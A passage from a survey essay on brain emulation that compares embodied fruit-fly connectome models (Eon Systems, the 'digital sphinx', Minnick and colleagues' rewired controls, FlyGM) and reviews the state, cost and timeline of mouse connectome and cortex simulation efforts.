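Asis had to add a good deal by hand. The model has no sense of pain, so the program stimulated the dopamine neurons directly. Different odors also activated almost the same neurons until Asis reversed the sign of 44 cells and made one class of connection eight times stronger. Minnick and colleagues had a similar problem. In their unmodified network, each of two test odors activated 68 percent of the odor-encoding neurons, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly. Asis could not test learning from reward because sugar failed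 to activate any of the model's 307 reward-signaling dopamine neurons.

Still, Asis is an independent researcher who had no funding for the project and wrote the code with an AI assistant, so a regulator could not assume that the synapses in a published model would stay fixed. Asis also connected the learning model to a simulated walking body, so its movements changed what it smelled.

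## Two fly brains in simulated bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks around a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and then eats a slice of banana. Eon had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Later that year, Minnick and colleagues put their model of a fly's brain and nerve cord into the same kind of body without training the network or its links to the body. Both simulated flies find what they are looking for, but they differ a lot in how strongly they support the claim that the fly's wiring produces the behavior.

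### The Eon fly

Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL built the body, called NeuroMechFly, from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 independent joints and runs in MuJoCo, a physics program that calculates forces and contacts. It also has simulated vision and smell, and controllers that can already make it walk. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that NeuroMechFly's developers had shown the body doing a task much like Eon's without a connectome.

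Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a closed loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. One cycle goes like this:

1. The program checks what is happening to the body. If a leg or the proboscis touches food, it activates taste neurons in the brain model. If "virtual dust" has built up on the antennae, it activates the touch-sensitive neurons there.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads from those neurons through the network.
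3. The program reads a handful of neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One called oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and aDN1 triggers grooming. The motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into joint movements for 15 milliseconds. The movements change what the fly touches, and the cycle starts again.

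In Eon's simulation, the wiring influences whether the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but it does not produce the movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps, and Eon simulates none of them. Eon compares the few descending neurons it uses to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they often work in groups.

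Eon also had to decide how fast a taste neuron should fire when a leg touches sugar, and how sharply the body should turn when DNa02 fires at a given rate. The connectome contains neither number. Eon writes that such mappings can be "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand", and that it chose its own this way.

Vision barely affected the fly's behavior. Eon ran a separate model of the fly's visual system and fed its activity into the brain model, but describes the result as "decorative" for now. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, says in its critique *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the flickering neurons in the video came from this visual model. If so, the brain activity on screen had little effect on the fly's behavior.

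Three accounts differ on how the fly came to walk, but in all of them the stepping comes from somewhere other than the connectome. Eon says it slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly controllers that had learned to imitate the walking of real flies. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a news report, says that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network by trial and error to earn more reward. Both could be true, since a program can reward a network for matching a real fly's movements. Carboncopies calls the walking and grooming "hard-coded routines". When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covered the announcement, Eon had not released the code that joins the brain to the body, so outsiders couldn't check these accounts.

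The announcements gave a different impression. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints part of a text in which Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described behaviors "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and gave the earlier brain model's accuracy as 95 percent. Both percentages match Shiu and colleagues' tests of the model without a body. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the fly with a body.

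Andregg did mention that the map is missing motor neurons and that the model lacks plasticity. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, later told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly." He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model, and the second name is accurate.

The LessWrong critique argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies adds that the sandpit may be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment, in which case a viewer can't tell whether the brain model affects which action the fly takes.

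This is mostly right. Signals from sugar and dust do have to pass through the wiring to reach MN9 and aDN1. Shiu and colleagues' experiments on living flies provide decent evidence that the model gets those two pathways right, and the video adds almost nothing to that evidence. The steering is new, and Eon has not published a comparison of its steering signals with those of a real fly.

### The digital sphinx

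About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded with a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, in which a simulated worm nervous system controls a simulated fly body. The mismatch is deliberate. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

Brunton and colleagues used a different fly body, which Vaxenburg and colleagues had built and trained to walk and fly. The simulation outputs 148 measurements of this body, such as the angles of its leg joints and how fast they are changing. They mixed these measurements at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. Activity then spread through the worm's network, whose connection strengths were fixed and based on synapse counts. An artificial neural network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs.

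Training changed only the decoder. A reinforcement learning program rewarded it when the leg joints moved as they do in recordings of real walking flies. Although the simulated fly's "brain" came from an animal with no legs, its joint angles and leg coordination after training closely matched those of a real fly.

The trick probably works because walking is a repeating cycle. The body's sensors measure where each leg is in its cycle, the worm network passes on a scrambled version of this information, and the decoder learns which forces should come next. The network only has to preserve enough information for the decoder to unscramble, and many networks can do that. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would work just as well. Seeing such a fly walk is therefore very weak evidence that its brain model is right.

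They did not try a random network. One of the reviewers whose comments eLife published with the preprint asked them to run one, along with a shuffled worm connectome. Other reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder may have picked up a rhythm that the worm's wiring generates. Rhythmic movement may also be unusually easy, and training a worm network to do something like visual navigation might be much harder. So the experiment is strong evidence that realistic walking doesn't require the right animal's brain, but weak evidence about more complicated behavior.

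The sphinx differs from Eon's design, because Eon says it set its mappings by hand instead of training a decoder. Eon's fly has a simpler version of the same problem, because its controllers can make the body walk with no brain attached. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that connecting any random network to NeuroMechFly the way Eon did might produce a walking fly.

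One reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. The most direct way to find out is to change the wiring, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behavior persists.

### A connectome that includes the nerve cord

Minnick and colleagues made this comparison using a newer map, the Brain And Nerve Cord connectome (BANC), published in *Nature* in June 2026. An international group imaged thin slices of one adult female's entire brain and nerve cord, then worked out which muscles and organs many of the neurons connect to. A modeler can use the map to follow a path from a sensory neuron through the brain to the neurons that move the legs, all in one animal. The male map from September 2026 also allows this.

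The BANC researchers estimated how strongly each neuron influences the others. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that most neurons controlling a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, thinks the loops drive most actions directly and the central brain acts more like a supervisor. If this is right, a model of only the brain, like Eon's, leaves out the circuits that start most leg movements.

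### An untrained network in the same body

Minnick and colleagues simulated 172,433 cells from the BANC, joined by 35.7 million synapses. About 6,400 of these cells are labeled in the map as non-neuronal, such as glia, but they have almost no synapses. Every neuron follows the equations from the previous section, with the same constants.

They joined the network to NeuroMechFly with two fixed rules, one for input and one for output. The loop repeats every 50 milliseconds, which is long enough for a signal to cross the network. The signal from a strong pulse of odor reaches the neurons that move the legs within 24 milliseconds.

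The input rule compares the odor on the left of the head, L, with the odor on the right, R:

a = (L − R) / mean odor

The odor receptors on the left then fire at 120 + 80a spikes per second, and those on the right at 120 − 80a. When something dark, such as a wall, fills the upper part of an eye's view, the rule also activates visual neurons that detect approaching objects.

For walking, NeuroMechFly's own controller produces the steps, using linked oscillators and reflexes that respond to stumbling. The network's leg motor neurons only set the size of each leg's movements.

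For steering, the program counts the spikes of neurons that carry signals out of the mushroom body, the fly's memory center. It subtracts the spikes of neurons that drive avoidance from those of neurons that drive approach, and divides by a constant to get a number called the valence, v. If v is positive, the program multiplies the movements of the legs on the side with the stronger odor by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

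where |e| = tanh((500a)²). Shorter steps on one side turn the fly toward that side. If v is negative, the program shortens the steps on the other side, and the fly turns away from the odor.

The number 500 makes this rule so sensitive that an odor only 0.3 percent stronger on one side brings |e| to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The intact network's valence of about 1.41 would then make the multiplier negative, so the program sets the multiplier to its minimum of 0.3. The fly's steps on that side shrink by 70 percent, and it turns sharply toward the odor. With a valence of 0.11, the steps shrink by only 9 percent.

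Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the program works out which way to turn, and that the brain model supplies one number, which determines whether and how strongly the fly should approach the odor.

### The rewired control

The control shuffles the receiving ends of all the connections. If neuron A connects to B with ten synapses and C connects to D with five, then after the shuffle A might connect to D with ten and C to B with five. Each neuron still has the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, and its outgoing connections keep their strength and sign, but its partners are random. Minnick and colleagues made a new shuffle for each simulated fly.

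The researchers ran 20 flies of each kind through nine arenas with 32 odor sources in total, most of them with walls in the way. For comparison, they also tested a random walk and programs given the sources' locations.

| Simulated fly | Sources reached, out of 32 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Intact wiring | 30.25 | 95 |
| Rewired control | 5.80 | 18 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 | 11 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 | 7 |
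| Knows the sources' positions, stops at walls | 29.00 | 91 |
| Knows the sources' positions, slides along walls | 32.00 | 100 |

The worst intact fly reached 27 sources, while the best rewired fly reached 11. The rewired flies could still walk, and they walked faster than the intact ones, at a median of 12.8 millimeters per second compared with 8.9. Judging the model only by whether it walked, as a viewer of Eon's video might, would therefore not have revealed that the brain was rewired.

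In a second test, Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from successful runs and played them back, regardless of sensory input, in a fly that started out turned 30 degrees from the original direction. These flies reached 2 percent of the sources, while flies with working senses reached 94 percent from the same rotated start. This shows that the fly wasn't following a fixed path that happened to pass the sources. The test is only weak evidence about the wiring, because almost any controller that steers by smell will fail if it can't smell.

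In the rewired fly, little activity reached the mushroom body. Its output neurons fired 7.5 spikes per cycle, compared with 154 in the fly with its real wiring. The valence fell from 1.41 to 0.11, too low for sharp turns.

Minnick and colleagues then replaced the network's valence with a constant, 1.44, in an arena with three sources behind a wall. Intact flies had reached all three sources there. With the constant, flies with a disconnected mushroom body went from reaching none to reaching all three, and rewired flies went from an average of 0.10 sources to 2.55. This suggests that a constant can do almost everything the mushroom body does for approaching an odor in this model.

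This comparison also has the fair tuning problem from the previous section. Minnick and colleagues tuned the constant that scales the valence on the intact network, then used the same value for the rewired ones. If they had tuned it separately for each rewired network, many of those flies would probably have found most of the sources, as long as their approach neurons fired more than their avoidance neurons. The 95 and 18 percent figures show that the real wiring delivers strong odor signals to the mushroom body's output neurons and that random wiring with the same settings doesn't. They aren't good evidence that the wiring computes how to navigate.

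The shuffle is also a fairly easy control to beat, because it destroys the large-scale layout of the nervous system along with the details. A stricter control could shuffle partners only within the same cell type or brain region. If the real wiring still performed better, that would show that the details matter too.

### Seven of 15 pathways

Minnick and colleagues also tested the network without a body, on 15 pathways that earlier experiments had linked to particular behaviors. They wrote down the criteria beforehand. A pathway passed if it activated its target, did not do so in the rewired control, and had the effect they had specified based on the animal's behavior.

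| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar activating MN9; bitter taste suppressing it; two tests of approaching objects activating the giant fiber, a neuron that triggers escape; two steering pathways, one of them DNa02; a grooming command reaching the front legs |
| Partly passed (4) | The giant fiber activating the jump motor neuron; steering by DNa01; a forward-walking command; a backward-walking command |
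| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs activating MN9; one type of visual neuron activating the giant fiber alone; a visual signal for retreat; a visual pathway used in courtship |

The partial passes reveal gaps in the map. The giant fiber makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump motor neurons, about 0.5 percent of their input, and cannot activate them in the model. In a real fly, electrical contacts also link these cells, but the map doesn't include them. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the pathway worked. The backward-walking command activated leg motor neurons, but the interface turns all leg activity into forward steps, so it can't show whether the fly would have walked backward.

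The share of a target's input that a pathway supplied explains many of the results. Pathways that supplied at least about 2 percent could activate the target if the stimulation was strong enough, while those that supplied 0.03 percent or less could not. This rule would be easy to check in living flies, and a modeler could use it to guess which parts of a connectome are trustworthy without further measurements. The exact threshold depends on the model's single value for synapse strength.

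The two steering pathways that passed would turn the simulated fly the wrong way. They met the criterion that activating a steering neuron on one side should increase activity in the leg motor neurons on that side. But in the simulated body, more activity means larger steps, and larger steps on the left turn the fly to the right. A real fly turns toward the side on which DNa02 is active, because DNa02 shortens the steps there. If steering pathways must also match the real fly's turning direction, five of the 15 pathways pass.

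The cause seems to be the same lack of activity in the rest of the network that made the original brain model miss Phantom, since DNa02 works partly by reducing other neurons' activity. When Minnick and colleagues kept the odor receptors firing, so that the rest of the network was active, the other steering neuron, DNa01, turned the simulated fly in the correct direction. With the hand-written turn rules switched off, activating the left DNa01 for two seconds turned the fly 116 degrees left, and activating the right one turned it 150 degrees right. Rewired flies turned left in both cases. Activating DNa02 on either side still had little effect in the same test.

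The DNa01 result is some of the best evidence in the study that real wiring can steer a body, because the turn came through the leg motor neurons and not through the odor rule. However, it shows only what happens when a researcher activates the neuron, and doesn't show when the fly itself would activate it.

### From approach to avoidance

The network's synapses are fixed by default, but Minnick and colleagues added a learning rule much like Asis's. The rule applied to 8,377 connections from the mushroom body's odor neurons to 50 of its output neurons, 41 of which drive approach. While a punishment signal was on, each connection weakened in proportion to the odor neuron's recent activity times the output neuron's spike count. The punishment signal came from the program, not from the network's own dopamine neurons.

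Before training, the approach neurons fired 103 spikes per cycle and the avoidance neurons 50. Dividing the difference by the scaling constant, 37.35, gives a valence of about 1.4. After six training runs of six seconds each, the approach neurons fired 37 spikes and the avoidance neurons 49, so the valence was about −0.3. The steering rule then turned the fly away from the odor. All 20 flies reached the source before training, and none did afterward.

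A control experiment by Minnick and colleagues showed that the simulated flies had not learned that the odor was bad. Flies given the punishment signal with no odor came to avoid the odor as strongly as flies given both together. About two thirds of the odor neurons in the mushroom body fired whether or not there was an odor, so punishment weakened their synapses either way.

The researchers traced this constant activity to a loop near the start of the smell pathway. One class of neurons there excites the cells that carry odor signals onward, and those cells excite it in return. The model treats all of the class's chemical synapses as full-strength excitation, so once the loop starts, it keeps itself going. In a real fly, much of this excitation passes through electrical contacts instead.

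Minnick and colleagues scaled the output of that class to 15 percent of its original strength. They chose this value by a rule fixed in advance, based on how many odor neurons respond in real flies and how much the responses to two odors overlap. With this change, punishment alone had almost no effect, and all 20 simulated flies still approached the odor. Punishment together with the odor made all 20 avoid it. The scaled network could therefore associate an odor with punishment, though it no longer exactly matched the mapped connectome.

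The flies in this experiment only had to tell an odor from no odor. Every odor receptor was active when the odor was present, so the test doesn't show that a fly can learn to avoid one smell and still approach another. Tests of the scaled network without a body suggest that it might be able to, because training on one odor weakened the response to an unrelated odor only 13 to 28 percent as much as it weakened the response to the trained one.

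Here too, the same learning in the network could lead to opposite behavior, depending on the interface code outside it. In another version, Minnick and colleagues calculated the valence by adding up all the output neurons' spikes, and allowed punishment to weaken all the synapses between odor neurons and output neurons. The synapses weakened as before, but 19 of the 20 trained flies still went to the odor, because a sum of spikes can't be negative and so could never make the fly turn away. Subtracting avoidance from approach has good biological support, since experiments on real flies have found output neurons with opposite effects.

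### How much each fly shows about the wiring

The Minnick model is much better evidence than the Eon fly, mainly because the researchers tested it with the wiring removed. They also published what the interface does, fixed most of their predictions in advance, and reported the pathways that failed. Eon has published no rewired control. A rewired fly would almost certainly still walk, so the control would have to measure something else, such as whether the fly still eats when it touches sugar and grooms when it is dusty.

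The Minnick model is evidence that real wiring, with crude neurons and no training, carries signals from many senses to the right places and can sometimes turn a body in the right direction when someone activates the right cell. This is a narrower claim than that the wiring produces navigation.

To support the broader claim, the network would have to steer toward an odor without a rule that supplies the odor's direction. Minnick and colleagues came close to testing this in one control, where they fixed the valence of intact flies at zero to switch off the odor part of the steering rule. The left and right odor receptors still fired at different rates, and the leg motor neurons still controlled the size of each leg's steps, which is how DNa01 had turned the fly. The wiring could therefore still have turned the fly toward the odor. The flies walked normally, but none reached an odor source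 in 20 runs.

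## The mouse: what exists and what is missing

As of early December 2026, nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain or built an emulation of one. Google and its partners published their map of the male fly's nervous system in September. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called it the largest brain map to date and described research on mice as ongoing. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. Researchers have mapped one small piece of the mouse brain in detail, built models of similar pieces, and simulated the whole cortex with connections that a program generated.

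The cortex is the layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain, where much of perceiving and deciding happens. Worms and flies do not have one. The mouse's cortex contains about 10 million neurons.

### One cubic millimeter

The best map of mouse wiring comes from the MICrONS project, which covered a cubic millimeter of one animal's visual cortex. The researchers recorded neurons while the mouse was alive, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* reports more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. About 120,000 of the cells are neurons, slightly fewer than in a fly's brain, but the cube has nearly ten times as many synapses as the FlyWire map.

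This cube has less than 0.2 percent of the mouse's neurons, and many of the axons in it come from cells outside, so anyone who simulates it has to invent the signals that arrive on those axons. A modeler therefore can't use it the way Shiu and colleagues used the fly map, which contains complete pathways from taste neurons to a motor neuron. The proofreading was still unfinished when Schons wrote about the project in 2026.

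The next step is a program that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. It aims to scan on the order of 10 cubic millimeters, about a thirtieth of a mouse brain, by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### Models of the cortex

The Allen Institute has been modeling the mouse's visual cortex for years. Its *Layer IV model of mouse primary visual cortex* describes a 45,000-neuron model of a single layer. Researchers gave the model a range of visual stimuli and compared its activity with recordings from live mice. It reproduced various observations, including some effects of switching neurons on or off with light. Reproducing those effects is stronger evidence for the model than matching ordinary activity, because it tests how the model responds to an intervention.

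A later model covers a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, by the Allen Institute's count. Its creators reported at the neuroscience conference CNS*2020 that it matched several experimental measures but not others.

The wiring in the larger model is statistical. Its creators used published experiments to infer how likely one type of neuron is to connect to another, and how strong such a connection tends to be. A program then uses those probabilities to generate the connections. If the probability is 10 percent and there are 1,000 candidates, a neuron gets about 100 randomly chosen partners.

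In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost 10 million neurons in 86 connected regions, with 26 billion synapses, according to the Allen Institute. The simulation models each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, with 15 types of ion channel (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). This is far more detail per neuron than any whole-brain fly model has. One second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute, according to GeekWire, on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes.

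The measured wiring is coarse. It comes from the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which shows how strongly brain regions connect to one another. A second database supplied the properties of different cell types. Neither records which individual neurons connect across the cortex, so a program generated the 26 billion synapses, and none is a copy of a particular synapse in a real mouse. The model also has fewer than 3,000 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,400 in the MICrONS cube.

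The fly experiments give some idea of how much generated wiring might impair a simulation. When Minnick and colleagues shuffled all of a fly's connections, hardly any odor signal reached its memory center, and the simulated fly rarely found its target. The Fugaku model should be less scrambled, since its regions connect in roughly realistic proportions. It is more like a shuffle within regions and cell types, which Minnick and colleagues did not try. So it's hard to say how much of a mouse's behavior such a network could reproduce, and researchers can't test this in the simulation because it has no body.

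The published video shows the cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the work, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that running a simulation of this size doesn't make it complete or accurate. The Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* calls the run a proof of concept. On the survey's scales from the first section, the model does very well on neuron detail but falls short of a minimal emulation, because it lacks a synapse-level connectome and has only about a seventh of the mouse's neurons.

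Human-sized simulations are even further ahead of the data. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, using wiring derived from brain scans that cannot resolve single neurons. To save memory, the program can regenerate synapses by a fixed procedure when it needs them instead of storing them. This works only because a procedure produced the synapses originally, so a modeler with a real connectome would have to store it.

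### What a mouse would cost, and when

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a plan for mapping the whole mouse brain. Schons compares the plan with newer methods and estimates the cost of a full emulation. Eon Systems, the company behind the embodied fly, has a much more ambitious schedule.

| Who | Goal | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | Whole-mouse connectome | $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading; up to 17 years |
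| Schons | Whole-mouse connectome | About $100 million; about five years |
| Schons | First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion, in the 2030s; possibly ten times the cost and ten years later |
| Eon Systems | Mouse emulation | Within two years |

The two connectome estimates differ mainly because of proofreading, in which people fix neurons that the tracing software has split or merged. Schons reports that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million person-years, compared with 33 person-years for the FlyWire map.

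In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a tracing program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize what real neurons look like. It rejects implausible joins and reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. On the Wellcome Trust's figures, this would lower the cost of proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million. However, Schons also gives a current price of about $1,000 to proofread one rodent neuron. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion, or almost $900 million after an 80-fold reduction.

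A $100 million connectome therefore needs more than PATHFINDER, and Schons is counting on two other methods. One is the tissue expansion that Boyden and Kording propose for the worm, which lets cheaper light microscopes replace electron microscopes. The other, from the nonprofit E11 Bio, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which appears as a distinct color and helps software recognize pieces of the same cell. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, assuming that proofreading is almost fully automated. That seems a safer estimate than $100 million.

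A connectome would not supply most of the numbers that a model's equations need. The best optical methods record about one million mouse neurons at once, or 1.4 percent of the brain, around 20 times a second. Schons's target is 200 samples a second from every neuron, which is 700 times as much data. The microscopes also cover only a small area, and researchers have to cut into the brain to reach neurons below the surface. Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will still be infeasible when proofreading is solved.

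Modelers would instead have to predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which researchers can measure in dead tissue. Boyden and Kording want to find out whether this works in the worm, and Schons calls the approach speculative. The billion-dollar estimate depends heavily on it, and also assumes that someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's. Schons expects that step to take three to eight years and probably cost about $100 million.

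Eon's two-year schedule is hard to reconcile with any of this. Counted from the company's fly announcement in March 2026, it would end in early 2028, around when the NIH program hopes to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain. Giving every synapse the same strength, as Shiu and colleagues did, might save Eon years of measurement, but it still requires a connectome. If Eon announces a mouse in 2028, the model will most likely have generated wiring or gaps filled in by training, and the first question will be how many of its connections were measured.

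AI could greatly speed up tracing and proofreading, which happen on a computer, and PATHFINDER has already cut the labor involved. Schons doubts that the rest of the process will speed up as much, because people must handle biological tissue in many of the steps, and chemistry limits how fast those steps can go.

### What a working mouse would add

Real worms and flies learn, and flies can find their way around, but mice do both far more flexibly. In a standard laboratory test of these abilities, researchers put a mouse in a round pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. At first the mouse finds the platform by chance. After several days of practice it swims there fairly directly, even from a new starting point, because it has learned where the platform is relative to landmarks around the room. It can remember the place days later, and if the researchers move the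 platform, it learns the new location.

None of the worm or fly models in the previous sections comes close to this. Minnick and colleagues' fly reached its targets because a hand-written rule compared the odor on its left and right, and the pool has no odor trail to follow. The mouse has to remember the layout and use it to choose a route. It relies on its visual cortex to recognize the landmarks and on the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, to learn the location. A simulation of the cortex alone would therefore probably fail the test even with perfect wiring.

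A whole-brain model with fixed synapses could pass part of the water maze test. If researchers mapped the brain of a mouse that had already learned the pool, and could work out the synapse strengths that store the memory, the model might swim to the platform. If they moved the platform, the model would return to the old place in trial after trial, because no trial would change its synapses. Neurons can hold information for a few seconds in their ongoing activity, so the model might keep track of where it had just searched, but it would not form a lasting memory of the new location.

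Most early mouse models probably wouldn't have the old memory either. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, which would give them the wiring of a typical mouse and no individual's memories. A model with generated wiring would also have no memories, because each neuron's partners were picked at random. These models might still process images or produce innate reactions, such as freezing when something looms overhead, but they could not learn a new task or place.

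A programmer could add plasticity, as Asis did for the fly with a single rule in the memory center. In a mouse, the rules differ between types of synapse, and nobody has measured them across the whole brain. Learning also takes a lot of simulated time, and at the speed of the Fugaku run, five days of a mouse's life would take 160 days to compute. Schons estimates that a much simpler model of the mouse brain, with each neuron as a single point, would need only about 20 GPUs, which is near the cluster size at which monitoring would start under the draft agreement.

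The pool could also be used to test a future mouse model. Testers would run the model through repeated trials without resetting it, move the platform, and measure whether it finds the new place faster with practice, then repeat the test with plasticity switched off. The improvement would disappear if it came from learning in the model's own synapses, and remain if it came from somewhere else, such as code in the interface. A model that passed could learn skills its makers never gave it, and the case for considering its welfare would be much stronger than for any current worm or fly model.

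## From brain model to useful controller

No mouse model could control anything yet, so the evidence on whether an animal model can become a useful controller comes from flies and worms. An engineer would want the controller to work in a body unlike the animal's and to go where it is told, but there is no reason to expect a faithful emulation of a fly to do either.

*The cyborg fly* (2026) connected the two maps of a fly's whole nervous system to a body and, without any training, replaced the body's actuators, the parts that do the work of muscles. Reflexes survived the change, but coordinated movement needed stand-ins that the connectome could control but not replace. Engineers who want more than reflexes have mostly turned to training, and how much of the animal remains afterward varies a lot.

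### FlyGM

The most thorough attempt so far is FlyGM, described in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026). The team built the FlyWire map into a trainable network and trained it to walk and fly in the same simulated fly body that the digital sphinx used.

FlyGM has no voltages or spikes. The state of each neuron is a list of 32 numbers, and H is the table of all these states. The wiring is a fixed table W, in which the entry for a connection from neuron u to neuron v is the number of excitatory synapses minus the number of inhibitory ones. When the fly walks, each control step goes like this:

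1. An encoder compresses 1,253 input numbers, such as joint angles and images from the eyes, into 32 numbers and passes them to the sensory neurons.
2. Each neuron adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the wiring: M = WH.
3. A small neural network f, the same one for every neuron, calculates the neuron's new state from this sum and from a descriptor η_v, a list of numbers specific to that neuron: H_new[v] = f(M[v], η_v). Activity passes through the wiring four times in this way.
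4. A decoder turns the states of the output neurons into commands for 59 actuators.

The biological parts are W and the labels that mark neurons as sensory, internal or output. Training sets everything else: the encoder, the function f, the descriptors and the decoder. The descriptors stand in for properties missing from the map, such as how excitable a neuron is, but Jin and colleagues fit them to the task rather than to recordings of real neurons.

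Even the biological parts of the model don't work as they do in a real fly. Every sensory neuron receives the same 32 numbers, so a smell neuron gets the same information about the leg joints as a touch neuron on the leg. Jin and colleagues also treat glutamate as excitatory. Shiu and colleagues found that this choice stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in their model, but FlyGM walks well with it, presumably because training compensates for it. Of the 1,253 inputs, 455 describe the path the fly should follow and the direction it should face, so the route is set outside the network.

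FlyGM first learned to match the commands of a standard neural network that the makers of the body had already trained to move like real flies. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it further. The walking and flying versions of FlyGM are separately trained networks. In flight, a built-in generator supplies the basic wingbeat, and FlyGM only modifies it.

Jin and colleagues trained several other networks the same way. These included a rewired control, a random network that kept only the total number of neurons and connections, and a standard network with four layers of 512 units and more adjustable parameters than FlyGM. The table shows how far the fly's orientation strayed from the target, in degrees.

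| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 rad/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| FlyGM, all connections equal, no descriptors | 5.00 | 6.59 | 8.52 | 13.23 |
| Rewired control | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
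| Standard network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

At the hardest setting, where the fly would turn full circle in less than a second, FlyGM's error is 8.29 degrees and the rewired control's is 13.55. FlyGM had the fly's synapse counts and signs, while every connection in the rewired control had the same strength, so the fairer comparison is with the version of FlyGM that has equal connections. Its error is 11.00 degrees, so about half of FlyGM's advantage comes from which neurons connect to which. The other half comes from the counts and signs. It's unclear whether these have to be on the right connections, since Jin and colleagues did not try a rewired network with shuffled counts and signs.

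The remaining advantage of two to three degrees appears at all four settings. It is better evidence for the wiring than it would be in an untrained model, because Jin and colleagues trained each network separately, whereas Minnick and colleagues ran their rewired flies with settings they had chosen for the real wiring. As in the Minnick study, though, shuffling the wiring within brain regions would have been a stricter test.

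Jin and colleagues also trained a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, arranged in ordinary layers, and it never learned to walk. Spiking networks are hard to train, so this result is weak evidence about flies, but it may explain why engineers who start from a connectome tend to discard the realistic neurons first.

FlyGM is less impressive as engineering. It takes longer to compute each step and needs more memory than a standard network. Its teacher was a standard network with four layers of 512 units, the same size as the one it outperformed, so ordinary methods had already solved the task. FlyGM is a trained controller built on a fly's wiring diagram. It doesn't meet the survey's minimum standard for an emulation because it has no spikes or spike timing.

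### Fly wiring in robots

Three other projects from 2026 carry something from the fly over to machines, all of them in simulation.

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 3,609 units that carry the labels of neurons in the male fly map. The network controls the legs and waist of a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The robot stayed up and made enough forward progress in 61 of 63 tests on slopes, stairs and rough ground. With a reference controller that also received measurements of the terrain's height, it did so in 62.

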